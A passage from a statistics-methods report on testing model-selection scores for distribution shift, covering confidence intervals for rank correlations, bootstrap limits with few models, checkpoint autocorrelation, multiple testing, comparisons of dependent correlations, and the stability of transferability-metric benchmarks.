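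The evaluator calculates z − 1.96 SE and z + 1.96 SE, then converts both limits back to correlations with ρ = (e^{2z} − 1) / (e^{2z} + 1).

For the five ImageNet models with ρ = 0.90, z is 1.472 and the standard error is √(1.405 / 2) = 0.838. The limits for z are −0.171 and 3.115, which correspond to correlations of −0.17 and 0.996. The table gives the same calculation for larger sets, assuming for now that the models are independent.

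| Selector or measure | Models | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torsion, ImageNet-C | 5 | 0.900 | −0.17 to 0.996 |
| Ricci-only, CIFAR-10.1 | 21 | 0.527 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| TopoGeoScore, CIFAR-10.1 | 21 | 0.945 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| STAMP, VinDr-CXR | 44 | 0.855 | 0.72 to 0.93 |

The Ricci-only result is significant, but the true correlation could be almost anywhere from negligible to strong. For five models, the interval includes nearly every positive correlation and some negative ones.

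Bonett and Wright checked their formula by simulating 20,000 samples for each of several true correlations and sample sizes. With 20 observations and a true ρ of 0.9, their intervals contained the true value 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for an older formula. With a true ρ of 0.95, the figures were 94.0% and 89.5%. Their smallest samples had 20 observations, so the interval for five models is an extrapolation and gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

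They also calculated that a 95% interval for ρ with a total width of 0.2 requires 27 models if ρ is 0.9, 72 if it is 0.8 and 246 if it is 0.5.

Mahbub and Biswas use Fisher's transformation to compute confidence intervals for their 27 ImageNet models, but with the standard error intended for Pearson's r, 1/√(n − 3). On Dollar Street, where ρ was 0.940, this gives an interval of 0.87 to 0.97, while Bonett and Wright's formula gives 0.85 to 0.98. The difference here is too small to change any conclusion.

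### Where bootstrap intervals fail

The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no formula for the standard error. The evaluator draws n models from the candidate set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and computes ρ. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the values of ρ as the interval.

Resamples of a very small set are too similar to the original data. If the rank correlation across five models is 1, it is also 1 in every resample that includes at least two different models. The interval then runs from 1 to 1, which suggests complete certainty. The correlation is undefined in resamples that contain the same model five times.

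When five models have ρ = 0.90, only one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order. More than half of all resamples leave out at least one model of this pair and therefore give ρ = 1. The 95% resampling interval runs from 0.11 to 1 and so excludes zero, although the exact two-sided p-value is 0.083 and the interval based on Fisher's transformation includes zero.

Small samples can also limit bootstrap intervals in medical research. *An Observational Study of Human Umbilical Cord Tissue Allografts for Paraspinal Muscle* could not compute a bootstrap interval for a Spearman correlation in a subgroup of seven patients because the data varied too little. Some versions of the bootstrap correct for bias and skewness, but *CT–Clinical Dissociation and Focal Obstruction in Feline Chronic Rhinosinusitis*, a pilot study with ten observations, warns that even these intervals contain the true value less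 often than they should in very small samples.

With 27 models, the bootstrap is more useful as a check. On Dollar Street, Mahbub and Biswas report a bootstrap interval of 0.80 to 0.99, wider than either interval from Fisher's transformation. On all five of their ImageNet targets, the bootstrap's lower limit is 0.03 to 0.08 below the other lower limit they publish. A cautious reader would use the wider interval, which still shows a strong correlation.

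### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a correlation of a specified size exists. Mahbub and Biswas estimated power by simulating 10,000 datasets for each combination of sample size and true ρ and counting how often the two-sided test was significant at the 5% level.

| Models | Power if true ρ = 0.5 | Power if true ρ = 0.7 | Power if true ρ = 0.8 |
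|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.682 | 0.966 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 0.721 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| 44 | 0.865 | 0.997 | above 0.999 |

With 27 models, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.5 almost a third of the time but would rarely miss one of 0.7. Weak correlations need many more models. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests of non-zero Kendall, Spearman* gives a rule of thumb that 8/r² observations provide at least 80% power for Pearson's correlation, which means 89 models for r = 0.3. An evaluator who finds no significant correlation among ten near-tied models has therefore learned little about whether a weak one exists.

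Mahbub and Biswas argue that their high statistical power rules out false positives from underpowered tests. However, power is the probability of detecting a correlation that exists. A test at the 5% level still gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no correlation, whether it uses 27 models or 2,700.

High power makes a significant result more believable, because a larger share of significant results then come from true correlations. Suppose half of all proposed scores have a true ρ of 0.7 and the rest have a true ρ of zero. With a power of 0.966, about 5% of significant results are false positives. If only one score in ten has this correlation, the figure rises to 32%. A result's credibility therefore also depends on how plausible the score was beforehand, which a power calculation does not account for.

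Testing against zero correlation also sets a low standard for a selector. Source accuracy had a ρ of 0.861 on VinDr-CXR, so almost any sensible measure of a model's quality would correlate with target performance. The power to detect an improvement of STAMP over source accuracy requires a separate calculation, and it may be much lower than the power to detect a nonzero correlation. Finally, the simulation assumes that the models are independent, which is not true of many candidate sets.

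### Checkpoints from one training run

The permutation test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, every order of the candidates is equally likely. This is not true of checkpoints from one run, because each is trained from the weights of the one before, so accuracy and most selection scores change gradually. A checkpoint with an unusually high value tends to have neighbours with high values too.

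Two gradually changing quantities can agree over long stretches by chance. Suppose a score drifts upward halfway through training for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and accuracy happens to be higher in the second half. About ten checkpoints then seem to confirm the relationship because of a single coincidence.

The effective sample size expresses how many independent candidates would give a correlation of the same reliability. Let φ₁ be the correlation between successive values of the score, and φ₂ the same for accuracy. These are called autocorrelations. In a simple model, values two checkpoints apart have a correlation of φ², values three apart have φ³, and so on. If the two series are unrelated and n is fairly large, the variance of their observed correlation is approximately

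(1/n) × (1 + 2φ₁φ₂ + 2(φ₁φ₂)² + 2(φ₁φ₂)³ + …) = (1/n) × (1 + φ₁φ₂) / (1 − φ₁φ₂)

For independent candidates, the variance would be about 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective n = n × (1 − φ₁φ₂) / (1 + φ₁φ₂)

For 21 checkpoints, the results are:

| φ₁ | φ₂ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

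If both autocorrelations are 0.8, the 21 checkpoints provide about as much information as five independent models. The correlation between two unrelated series then has a standard deviation of about 0.47, instead of the 0.22 for 21 independent models. By this approximation, chance would produce a |ρ| above 0.436, the two-sided 5% threshold for that case, about a third of the time.

TopoGeoScore's correlation of 0.945 on CIFAR-10.1 has a confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.98 if its 21 checkpoints are treated as independent. If the score and the accuracy each had an autocorrelation of 0.8, the effective sample size would be about 4.6, and the same formula would give an interval of −0.07 to 0.999. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because the paper does not report autocorrelations, and the formula is unreliable for such a small effective sample. The approximation also assumes that both series vary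 around constant levels, whereas accuracy usually rises during training. An evaluator therefore has to remove this trend before estimating the autocorrelations, and the estimates from 21 points will be rough. Still, the original interval is too narrow unless the score or the accuracy varies almost independently from one checkpoint to the next.

Saving checkpoints more often adds almost no information. If values ten epochs apart have an autocorrelation of 0.8, the model implies 0.978 for values one epoch apart. Saving every epoch over the same period gives 201 checkpoints instead of 21, but the effective sample size is still about 4.5. A standard test on the 201 checkpoints would nevertheless give a much smaller p-value.

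Some researchers resample blocks of consecutive observations to preserve this dependence. *Temperature Anomalies and Structural Change in Global and Mediterranean Apiculture Systems* does so for yearly data, with blocks 15% as long as the series. With 21 checkpoints, each block would contain four checkpoints and each resample only six blocks, so the resulting interval would also be rough.

A claim that a selector works on new training runs needs evidence from several independent runs, which even 201 checkpoints from one run cannot provide. An evaluator can compute one correlation per run, preferably adjusted for training progress, and treat these correlations as the data. If the selector has no value, each correlation is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability that all k have the same sign is 2/2ᵏ. This is 0.063 for five runs and 0.031 for six, so six short runs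 can support the claim.

Hazratian and colleagues also study six checkpoints from one fine-tuning run of ConvNeXt-T. Most measures had similar correlations on two re-collected test sets used as targets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Hazratian and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the ranking signal hardly depends on the target. But both sets of correlations use the same six checkpoints and the same scores. If the checkpoints rank similarly on the two test sets, the correlations will be similar even for a measure that matches the ranking by luck.

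### Related models in a larger pool

Models from separate training runs can also be related. The 44 chest X-ray models of Mahbub and Biswas include five sizes of ResNet and three of DenseNet, and 31 of the 44 share one training procedure. If a score happens to favour a family that does well on the target, every model in that family contributes to the correlation.

To check whether similarity within architecture families had produced their result, Mahbub and Biswas repeated their analysis with ten ImageNet models, one from each family. The correlation was 0.986, far above the two-sided 5% threshold of 0.648 for ten models. This is good evidence against that explanation, although models from different families can still share training data and methods.

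In their leave-one-out analysis, removing any one of the 27 ImageNet models changed ρ by at most 0.026. This shows that no single model is responsible for the correlation, but a family of related models still could be, because removing one member leaves the others in. Leaving out whole families would be a stronger check.

### The p-value from 105 rows

Pooling several targets can exaggerate the evidence even more. Hazratian and colleagues report a pooled correlation of 0.641 for TopoGeoScore on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻¹³. That p-value treats the 105 rows of data as independent models, but the rows come from only 21 checkpoints, each tested at five corruption severities, and a checkpoint that does well at one severity usually does well at the next.

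If an evaluator pastes five copies of the same 21 rows into one file, ρ does not change, but the program calculates the p-value for 105 observations. With n = 21, a correlation of 0.641 has a p-value of about 0.002, roughly ten billion times the published value. The five severities are not exact copies, so 0.002 is not the correct p-value, but the comparison shows how strongly the result depends on counting rows as independent models.

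Analysing each severity separately leads to the same conclusion. TopoGeoScore's correlation was higher at every severity than in the pooled data, but the p-values for single severities, from 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, were all larger than the pooled p-value.

A better test would keep each checkpoint's five accuracies together, shuffle the 21 scores among the checkpoints and recompute the pooled correlation after each shuffle. Similarly, a bootstrap for the corrupted images would resample whole checkpoints, keeping each one's score and five accuracies together. *A Weak Temporal Association Between Multi-Week Geomagnetic Activity and Satellite-Derived Solar-Induced Chlorophyll* uses this approach for repeated measurements of the same map cells, resampling whole cells with all their measurements.

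Both procedures account for the repeated scores but not for the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints. All 105 rows come from one training run, so the effective number of candidates may be closer to five than to 21. With only five candidates, a correlation of 0.641 could easily arise by chance.

### Trying many measures

The p-values so far assume that the evaluator tested one score chosen in advance. Researchers often compute many and then discuss the strongest. With five models, an uninformative measure has a |ρ| of at least 0.9 with probability 10/120, or one in 12. If someone tries 20 such measures, the expected number that reach this level is 20/12, or about 1.7. If the measures are also independent of one another, the probability that at least one does so is

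1 − (11/12)²⁰ = 0.82

A correlation of 0.9 is thus the likely outcome of this search even when no measure has any value.

Measures in the same family usually rank models similarly. This does not change the expected number of chance findings, but when one measure has a high correlation by chance, others in its family tend to have one too. The four measures with ρ = 0.90 on ImageNet-C are torsion and three measures from the Hodge family, so they could represent only one or two separate findings.

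The choice of outcome gives more chances to find a high correlation. For the five ImageNet models, the paper plots at least ten measures against source accuracy, target accuracy and the drop between them. That makes at least 30 correlations, and two or three of them would be expected to reach 0.9 or beyond by chance.

Another of the paper's experiments has the same problem. It covers five language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The target is HANS, a test set on which superficial cues such as shared words are misleading. Many measures correlated strongly with source accuracy, but their correlations with HANS accuracy were weaker and sometimes inconsistent. Their correlations with the drop in accuracy were typically about −0.9, which Hazratian and colleagues take as evidence that the measures capture robustness. With five models, a single correlation of −0.9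 has an exact two-sided p-value of 0.083, before correcting for the number of measures or the choice between outcomes.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 measures, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

| Models | Smallest possible two-sided p | Can any of 20 measures pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0167 | no |
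| 6 | 0.0028 | no |
| 7 | 0.0004 | only with perfect agreement or reversal |

With five models, even four measures are too many to test, because the required p-value is then 0.0125. The correction has much less effect with 21 independent models, where a |ρ| of at least 0.647 is enough even for 20 measures. Small sets of candidate models are therefore especially unsuitable for searching among many measures.

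The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when measures are similar. A permutation test can account for this similarity. The evaluator repeatedly shuffles the target accuracies among the models, computes |ρ| for every measure and records the largest value. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which this maximum is at least as high as the observed maximum. Each shuffle uses the same accuracies for all measures, so the null distribution reflects how similar the measures are.

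A correction for multiple testing must count every measure the researchers tried, not just those they report. If they don't know how many they tried, they can use the existing models to choose one measure and the expected direction of its correlation, then test it once on new models.

### How often chance gives a zero gap

The gap to oracle has its own null distribution. If the selector's choice is unrelated to accuracy, it picks each of the n candidates with probability 1/n, so the exact p-value for an observed gap is the share of candidates whose gap is no larger. The test is one-sided because only small gaps are evidence in the selector's favour.

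If one candidate is clearly the best, the p-value for a zero gap is 1/n:

| Models | Probability that a random pick is the oracle |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 21 | 4.8% |
| 44 | 2.3% |

A zero gap on five models is no evidence on its own, because choosing a model at random would achieve it one time in five. The running example has six checkpoints, so Q's zero gap has a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17. P chose C, and four of the six checkpoints have a gap no larger than C's, so P's p-value is 4/6, or about 0.67.

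With 21 candidates, a random pick has a zero gap with probability 1/21, or 4.8%, so a zero gap is barely significant at the 5% level. This calculation remains valid for checkpoints from one run if the null hypothesis is a random pick, because it makes no assumption about how accuracy varies along the run. But many poor selectors do not pick at random. For example, a score that rises throughout training always selects the last checkpoint, which is often among the best. Ties also make a zero gap more likely by chance. If three of the 21 checkpoints share the highest measured accuracy, the probability rises to 3/21, or 14%.

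Testing a selector on several independent candidate sets can give stronger evidence. If each set has five models, random choice would pick the oracle in both of two sets with a probability of 1/25, or 4%, and in at least three of five sets with a probability of 5.8%. In the needle-threading experiment of Kim and colleagues, RACE found the best of 12 checkpoints in nine of ten training runs, which random picks would achieve about twice in a billion attempts. Chance can't plausibly explain that result, but a fixed rule such as always taking a late checkpoint might.

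An evaluator can test the average gap instead of the number of hits by picking one candidate at random from each set, averaging their gaps and repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average is no larger than the selector's. Each candidate set counts equally, however many checkpoints it contains.

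## Testing whether one selector is better than another

A paper that introduces a selector usually claims that the new selector outperforms existing ones. This claim needs a test of the difference between the new selector and an existing one, and evidence that the new selector beats chance doesn't support it.

### Why two p-values do not compare two selectors

Suppose the scores from two selectors have correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 with target accuracy over 21 independent models. The two-sided 5% threshold for 21 models is 0.436, so the first correlation is significant and the second is not. But 21 models are far too few to detect a difference of 0.06. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.77.

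The opposite mistake is to treat two significant results as equally good. Torsion-only and Ricci-only, two of Hazratian and colleagues' geometric scores, had correlations of 0.913 and 0.527 over the same 21 checkpoints. Both pass the significance threshold, but if the checkpoints were independent, the difference between them would also be significant, with a p-value below 0.003.

A test of the difference between two selectors' correlations must account for both being computed from the same target accuracies. If one checkpoint does well on the test images by chance and both selectors rank it highly, both correlations rise. The more similar the two selectors' scores are, the more of this shared luck cancels out of the difference. The test therefore also needs the correlation between the two sets of scores. Papers rarely report it, although anyone with the scores can compute it.

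### Tests for dependent correlations

Three tests are in common use. Williams's test, published in 1959, compares the difference between two correlations using a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Steiger reviewed such tests in 1980 and recommended Williams's over an older one. He also gave versions based on Fisher's transformation, including one for two correlations that share no variable. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin proposed a simpler formula in 1992 and extended it to more than two selectors.

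Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the two selectors' correlations with target accuracy, z₁ and z₂ their Fisher transforms, and ρ₁₂ the correlation between the two scores. The formula of Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin is

Z = (z₁ − z₂) × √( (n − 3) / ( 2(1 − ρ₁₂)h ) )

with

m = (ρ₁² + ρ₂²)/2,  f = (1 − ρ₁₂) / ( 2(1 − m) ),  h = (1 − f·m) / (1 − m)

If f comes out above 1, one uses 1 instead. A Z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the two-sided 5% level.

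On CIFAR-10.1, with the signs reversed as before, TopoGeoScore had a correlation of 0.945 and the torsion-only score had a correlation of 0.913. Their Fisher transforms are 1.783 and 1.545, which differ by 0.238. The paper's main text does not give the correlation between the two scores, so the table uses two plausible values for it.

| Assumed correlation between the scores | h | Z | p | Williams's t | p |
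|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.01 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 6.16 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.20 |

The difference is not significant in either case, even if the 21 checkpoints are independent. It would be significant only if the two scores were correlated at about 0.98 or more. At a correlation of 0.90, a difference of this size would need 72 independent models to be significant.

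The 21 checkpoints come from one training run. If they carried only as much information as five independent models, Z would fall by two thirds, to 0.34 or 0.43. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that learning the weights improved the ranking.

All three tests assume normally distributed data and Pearson correlations, so they are only approximate for ranks. A permutation test avoids these assumptions. The evaluator converts both selectors' scores to ranks, swaps the two ranks for about half of the models, chosen at random, and recomputes the difference in correlation. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference would arise if the two selectors' ranks were interchangeable. The test still requires the models to be independent.

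### STAMP against source AUROC

Mahbub and Biswas tested their selector, STAMP, against the baseline of source AUROC. They put the performance measures of 44 chest X-ray models on the probit scale and used Steiger's test to compare the two selectors on three external collections.

| Target | r of STAMP | r of source AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| CheXpert | 0.708 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.760 | 0.832 |

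Mahbub and Biswas report no significant difference, with p-values of at least 0.541. These p-values look too large for the published correlations. On MIMIC-CXR, the p-value would be 0.37 even if the two correlations were independent, and their dependence lowers it further. A correlation of 0.80 between STAMP and source AUROC would account for STAMP's partial correlation. With that value, the formula above gives p-values of 0.44, 0.21 and 0.18. Mahbub and Biswas may have tested a different set of correlations. The differences are not significant on either calculation.

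But the test does not show that STAMP is as good as source AUROC. With the same assumed correlation of 0.80, the 95% interval for the difference in Fisher transforms on MIMIC-CXR runs from −0.09 to 0.49, where positive values favour source AUROC. The data are compatible with both a slight advantage for STAMP and a considerable one for source AUROC. Source AUROC was ahead on all three collections, but these results are not independent because they come from the same 44 models.

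### Paired tests over many candidate sets

Comparing two selectors by their gaps to the oracle requires several candidate sets, because each selector makes only one choice per set. The natural quantity to use is the difference between the two selectors' gaps in the same set. If all the candidates in a set are close to the oracle, both gaps will be small, and taking the difference removes this shared effect.

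The sign test counts the sets on which each selector has the smaller gap. If neither selector is better, each has a probability of one half of winning a given set, and the probability that one of them wins all K sets is 2/2ᴷ. A significant result at the two-sided 5% level therefore requires at least six sets, and with six, the same selector must win them all. With ten sets it must win at least nine, and with 26 sets at least 19.

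The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. It ranks them by absolute size and adds up the ranks of those that favour one selector. The exact p-value comes from listing all 2ᴷ ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the ranks, so this test also needs at least six sets. The table shows two hypothetical comparisons over eight sets. A positive number means the new selector's gap is smaller by that many percentage points.

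| Differences in gap | Mean | Sign test p | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, −3.1 | 0.4 | 0.070 | 0.195 |

The new selector wins on seven of the eight sets in both rows, so the sign test gives the same result for each row. The Wilcoxon test gives different results because the one loss is trivial in one row and the largest difference in the other. This test compares the sizes of differences across sets, which makes sense only if a point of accuracy matters about equally in each set. If it doesn't, the evaluator can use normalized regret.

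When both selectors choose the same model for a set, the difference is zero. The usual versions of both tests drop these sets, so a large benchmark may contain few informative comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared selection by source accuracy with a rule that picks, among near-tied checkpoints, the one with the most trustworthy probabilities. The two rules chose different checkpoints in 264 of 540 training runs. The new rule lowered target accuracy in 118 of those runs, so it raised accuracy in at most 146. A sign test on 146 wins and 118 losses gives a p-value of about 0.10, before accounting for similarities between runs.

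An average can also depend on a single run. Liu and colleagues tried a version of their rule that includes an additional measure of calibration. It picked the same checkpoint as the original in 491 of the 540 runs. It lowered the negative log-likelihood, a loss that grows without limit when a model is confidently wrong, by an average of 0.140. One run, with a difference of 73.2, accounted for nearly all of this reduction, and without it the average was 0.004. A signed-rank test would have given that run the highest rank, no matter how far its difference exceeded the others.

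For more than two selectors, Demšar recommended the Friedman test in a 2006 paper on comparing classifiers over several datasets. The evaluator ranks the k selectors within each of K candidate sets, with 1 for the best, and computes each selector's average rank R_j. The statistic is

χ² = 12K / ( k(k + 1) ) × ( Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4 )

If all k selectors are equally good and the number of sets, K, is not too small, the Friedman statistic χ² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For example, if three selectors have average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, χ² is 5.0 (p = 0.082) with 10 sets and 10.0 (p = 0.007) with 20 sets.

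A significant result means only that the selectors are not all equal. To find out which ones differ, Demšar used the Nemenyi test, in which two selectors differ significantly if their average ranks are far enough apart. For three selectors and 20 sets, the required distance is 0.74. The best and worst selectors in the example are 1.0 apart, which is a significant difference, but neither differs significantly from the middle one. If the aim is to test one new selector against several baselines, correcting only for those comparisons gives a more sensitive test than comparing every pair.

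### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the average difference between two selectors' results. The evaluator resamples whole candidate sets, keeping both results for each set together, and averages the differences in each resample.

Resampling both selectors' results in pairs, one pair per set, can make the interval much narrower. Suppose the normalized regrets of two selectors each have a standard deviation of 0.2 over 26 sets and a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.030. Resampling the selectors separately would give 0.055.

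Nakai and colleagues used this method to compare families of measures over their 26 candidate sets. For each set, they averaged the normalized regrets of all the selectors in a family. This average represents the regret of someone who commits to a family without knowing which member is best, rather than the regret of any selector an engineer could use. Calibration measures had an average normalized regret of 0.223, and negative differences in the table favour them.

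| Calibration measures compared with | Difference in normalized regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization measures (based on gradients) | 0.002 | −0.047 to 0.060 |
| Source baselines | −0.060 | −0.135 to 0.011 |
| Random pick | −0.171 | −0.251 to −0.082 |

The calibration family clearly did better than a random pick on these sets, but it compares less favourably with the source baselines than the average suggests. The baselines are accuracy and loss, each measured on the training data and on held-out source data. Held-out loss did badly and raised the baselines' average regret to 0.283. Held-out accuracy, the baseline an engineer would probably use, had a regret of 0.178, which is lower than the calibration family's average.

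### What to resample

Bootstrap intervals measure the uncertainty from drawing a new sample of whatever the evaluator resamples. The evaluator should resample the unit of replication, which is the thing that would have to be repeated independently to test the claim again.

| Claim about the better selector | What to resample |
|---|---|
| It does better on these models with other images from the same target | Test images |
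| It does better on new runs of the same training methods | Whole runs, with all their checkpoints |
| It does better on architectures not yet tried | Architecture families |
| It does better under other shifts | Datasets, with all their runs |

Resampling smaller units than the claim requires usually makes the interval too narrow. If the units fall into groups of m, and the differences within a group have a correlation of c, the standard error is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

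√( 1 + (m − 1)c )

This can happen with the 26 candidate sets of Nakai and colleagues, which cover two shifted targets. Their selectors use only source data, so a selector picks the same run for both targets whenever the two sets contain the same runs. If every group of runs appears once with each target, there are only 13 groups, and the factor could be as high as √2. The interval for calibration against a random pick would then run from about −0.29 to −0.05, so the conclusion would still hold. The 26 sets also contain only three architectures, and if the architecture is the unit, even three wins out of three give a two-sided p-value of 0.25.

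Liu and colleagues used the larger of the two designs. They developed their rule on PACS and evaluated it on 360 runs from OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. The runs cover every combination of the two datasets, five training algorithms, four target domains per dataset, three hyperparameter seeds and three training seeds. Target accuracy averaged 0.21 percentage points higher with the rule than with selection by source accuracy, with a 95% interval of −0.06 to +0.50 from 10,000 paired resamples of whole runs.

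The unit of analysis strongly affects how convincing this gain looks. The 360 runs form ten combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and the average change was positive in all ten, from +0.03 to +0.53 points. A sign test on the ten combinations would give a p-value of 0.002. But within each dataset, all five algorithms are tested on the same four target domains, so a peculiarity of one domain can affect all five results. The agreement suggests that the gain might recur with a sixth algorithm on these domains. It is much weaker evidence about new domains, and on another dataset, PACS, the average change was negative for four of the five algorithms.

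Even the interval based on runs may be too narrow. Each of the eight target domains contributes 45 runs. If differences from the same domain had a correlation of only 0.05, the interval would widen by a factor of √(1 + 44 × 0.05), or 1.8, to about −0.29 to +0.71. This correlation is invented for illustration, but it shows that even weak dependence can widen the interval considerably when groups are large. Liu and colleagues state that their intervals do not model the dependence between runs with shared seeds.

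In a smaller study, Liu and colleagues took more account of the experimental design. The study covers two training algorithms on the same two datasets and includes selection by accuracy on a domain left out of training. They resampled nine blocks, each a combination of a hyperparameter seed and a training seed, and kept each block's target domains together. When they also used the selectors to choose between hyperparameter seeds, only three blocks remained. Three blocks allow only ten distinct resamples, ignoring order, and they treat the resulting intervals as only descriptive.

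A correlation measured on 40 models and 2,000 images would change with other models and with other images. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) addresses the same problem for automatic scores of text summaries, which researchers judge by their correlation with human ratings. The method resamples summarization systems and documents together, which correspond to the models and test images here. To compare two selectors this way, the evaluator would draw models and images with replacement, recompute every accuracy on the drawn images, and then recompute the difference between the selectors' correlations.

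Near-ties are also a problem in evaluating summarization metrics. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) computed correlations with human ratings using only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small amounts common in practice. For ROUGE, a widely used score based on shared words, the best estimate of the correlation was close to zero. They also found that computing automatic scores on the whole test set, rather than only on the summaries that people had rated, makes the estimated correlations more precise. A selector based on unlabelled target images could benefit in the same way, since it can use all the images even if only some have labels.

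### Why an interval that includes zero does not show equality

An interval contains all the differences reasonably compatible with the data. The interval from −0.06 to +0.50 points is compatible with no effect on accuracy, but also with a gain of half a point. Liu and colleagues state that an accuracy interval containing zero does not establish equivalence. A study may find no significant difference only because it was too small, and an evaluator could get that result for almost any pair of selectors by testing them on very few sets.

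To show that two selectors are practically equal, the evaluator first has to decide what difference would be too small to matter. If this margin is 0.25 points, the whole interval must lie between −0.25 and +0.25. The result of Liu and colleagues fails this test because of its upper end. (The standard equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, which is somewhat narrower.)

Often the evaluator only needs to show that the new selector is not appreciably worse. If Liu and colleagues had set a tolerable average loss of 0.1 points in advance, the lower limit of −0.06 would have been within it, provided that the runs were independent. This would apply only to the average loss, and over all 540 runs, including those on PACS, one run in 20 lost 3 points or more.

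The estimated difference between calibration and optimization measures is almost exactly zero, but this does not show that the two families are equal, because the interval extends to about 0.05 in favor of either one. That is as large as the difference between the best individual selector in the same study (0.132) and held-out source accuracy (0.178). Nakai and colleagues conclude only that the data do not identify a dominant family.

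### When the winner depends on the experiment

All these tests treat the experimental setup as fixed. An evaluator who used a different target dataset, different candidate models or a different measure of agreement might find a different winner. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for a closely related task in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* A transferability metric ranks pretrained models by how well they are expected to perform on a target dataset after fine-tuning (further training on target data). Unlike most selectors in this report, these metrics use labelled target examples, and the models are fine-tuned after selection.

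One study compared five metrics in about 715,000 variations of an experiment. Each variation combines a pool of candidate models, a target dataset and one of four measures of agreement. Three of the measures are correlations: Pearson's r, Kendall's τ and a version of τ that gives more weight to the best models. The fourth is the chosen model's accuracy divided by the oracle's.

To measure stability, they compared pairs of experiments that differ in only one component. Each experiment gives a ranking of the five metrics from best to worst, and Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings in a pair agree. A component's setup-stability score is the average τ over all pairs that differ only in that component. The score is 1 if changing the component never affects the ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance would predict.

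| Component changed | Choosing a pretraining dataset for segmentation | Choosing an architecture for classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of agreement | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of candidates | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The target dataset matters most in both tasks. In segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, a score of 0.23 means that two target datasets agree on which of two metrics is better only about 62% of the time, ignoring ties. For example, the metric LEEP consistently beat LogME on a dataset of aerial images but consistently lost to it on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A paper that used only one of these datasets would have reported a clear winner, and a significance test across its candidate pools would not have shown that the winner depends on the dataset.

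The win rate is the share of experiments in which a metric comes first. Averaged over the evaluation measures, LogME had the highest win rate in segmentation, at 56%, and 𝒩LEEP, a variant of LEEP, had the lowest, at 4%. In classification, 𝒩LEEP averaged 73% and LogME 17%, but the winner depended on the measure. 𝒩LEEP won 80% to 93% of the classification experiments under the three correlations. When the measure was the accuracy of the chosen model, LogME won 53% and 𝒩LEEP 30%, so an engineer who wants the most accurate model would prefer LogME.

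The number of experiments greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence. The segmentation study uses each of its 17 datasets in turn as the target for models trained on the other 16, which gives 272 fine-tuned models. It then forms every possible pool of 11 from the 16 candidates, so any two pools for the same target share at least six models. The classification study has 19 architectures and nine targets, and any two of its pools share at least nine of their 14 models. This overlap helps explain why changing the pool had the least effect. For a claim about new targets, the sample size is 17 in the segmentation study and nine in the classification study.

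A third experiment shows that a design flaw can determine which metric scores best. The researchers ranked 100 target datasets for one fixed model, creating each dataset by sampling between 2% and 100% of the classes in a larger one. Counting the classes gave an average weighted τ of 0.866, close to the best metric's 0.898, because tasks with more classes are harder. LogME scored −0.781, the worst result. When every dataset contained half the classes, the class count could no longer rank them, and LogME rose to 0.462, ahead of LEEP and one other metric.

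### Medical images and the choice of reference

In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (August 2026), Claßen, Sourget and colleagues varied the sample of target data while keeping the target dataset the same. They tested seven transferability metrics on eight medical image datasets, each with 12 candidate pretrained models. They used five random seeds to draw subsets of 5% to 75% of each dataset's training data, keeping the class proportions the same.

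The rankings varied most for small samples. The smallest target dataset has 546 breast ultrasound images for training, so a 5% subset contains about 27. On these subsets, LogME ranked a model pretrained on blood cells first with four of the five seeds and last with the other. LEEP ranked the same model last every time. A study with a single seed could therefore have found that the two metrics completely agreed or completely disagreed about this model.

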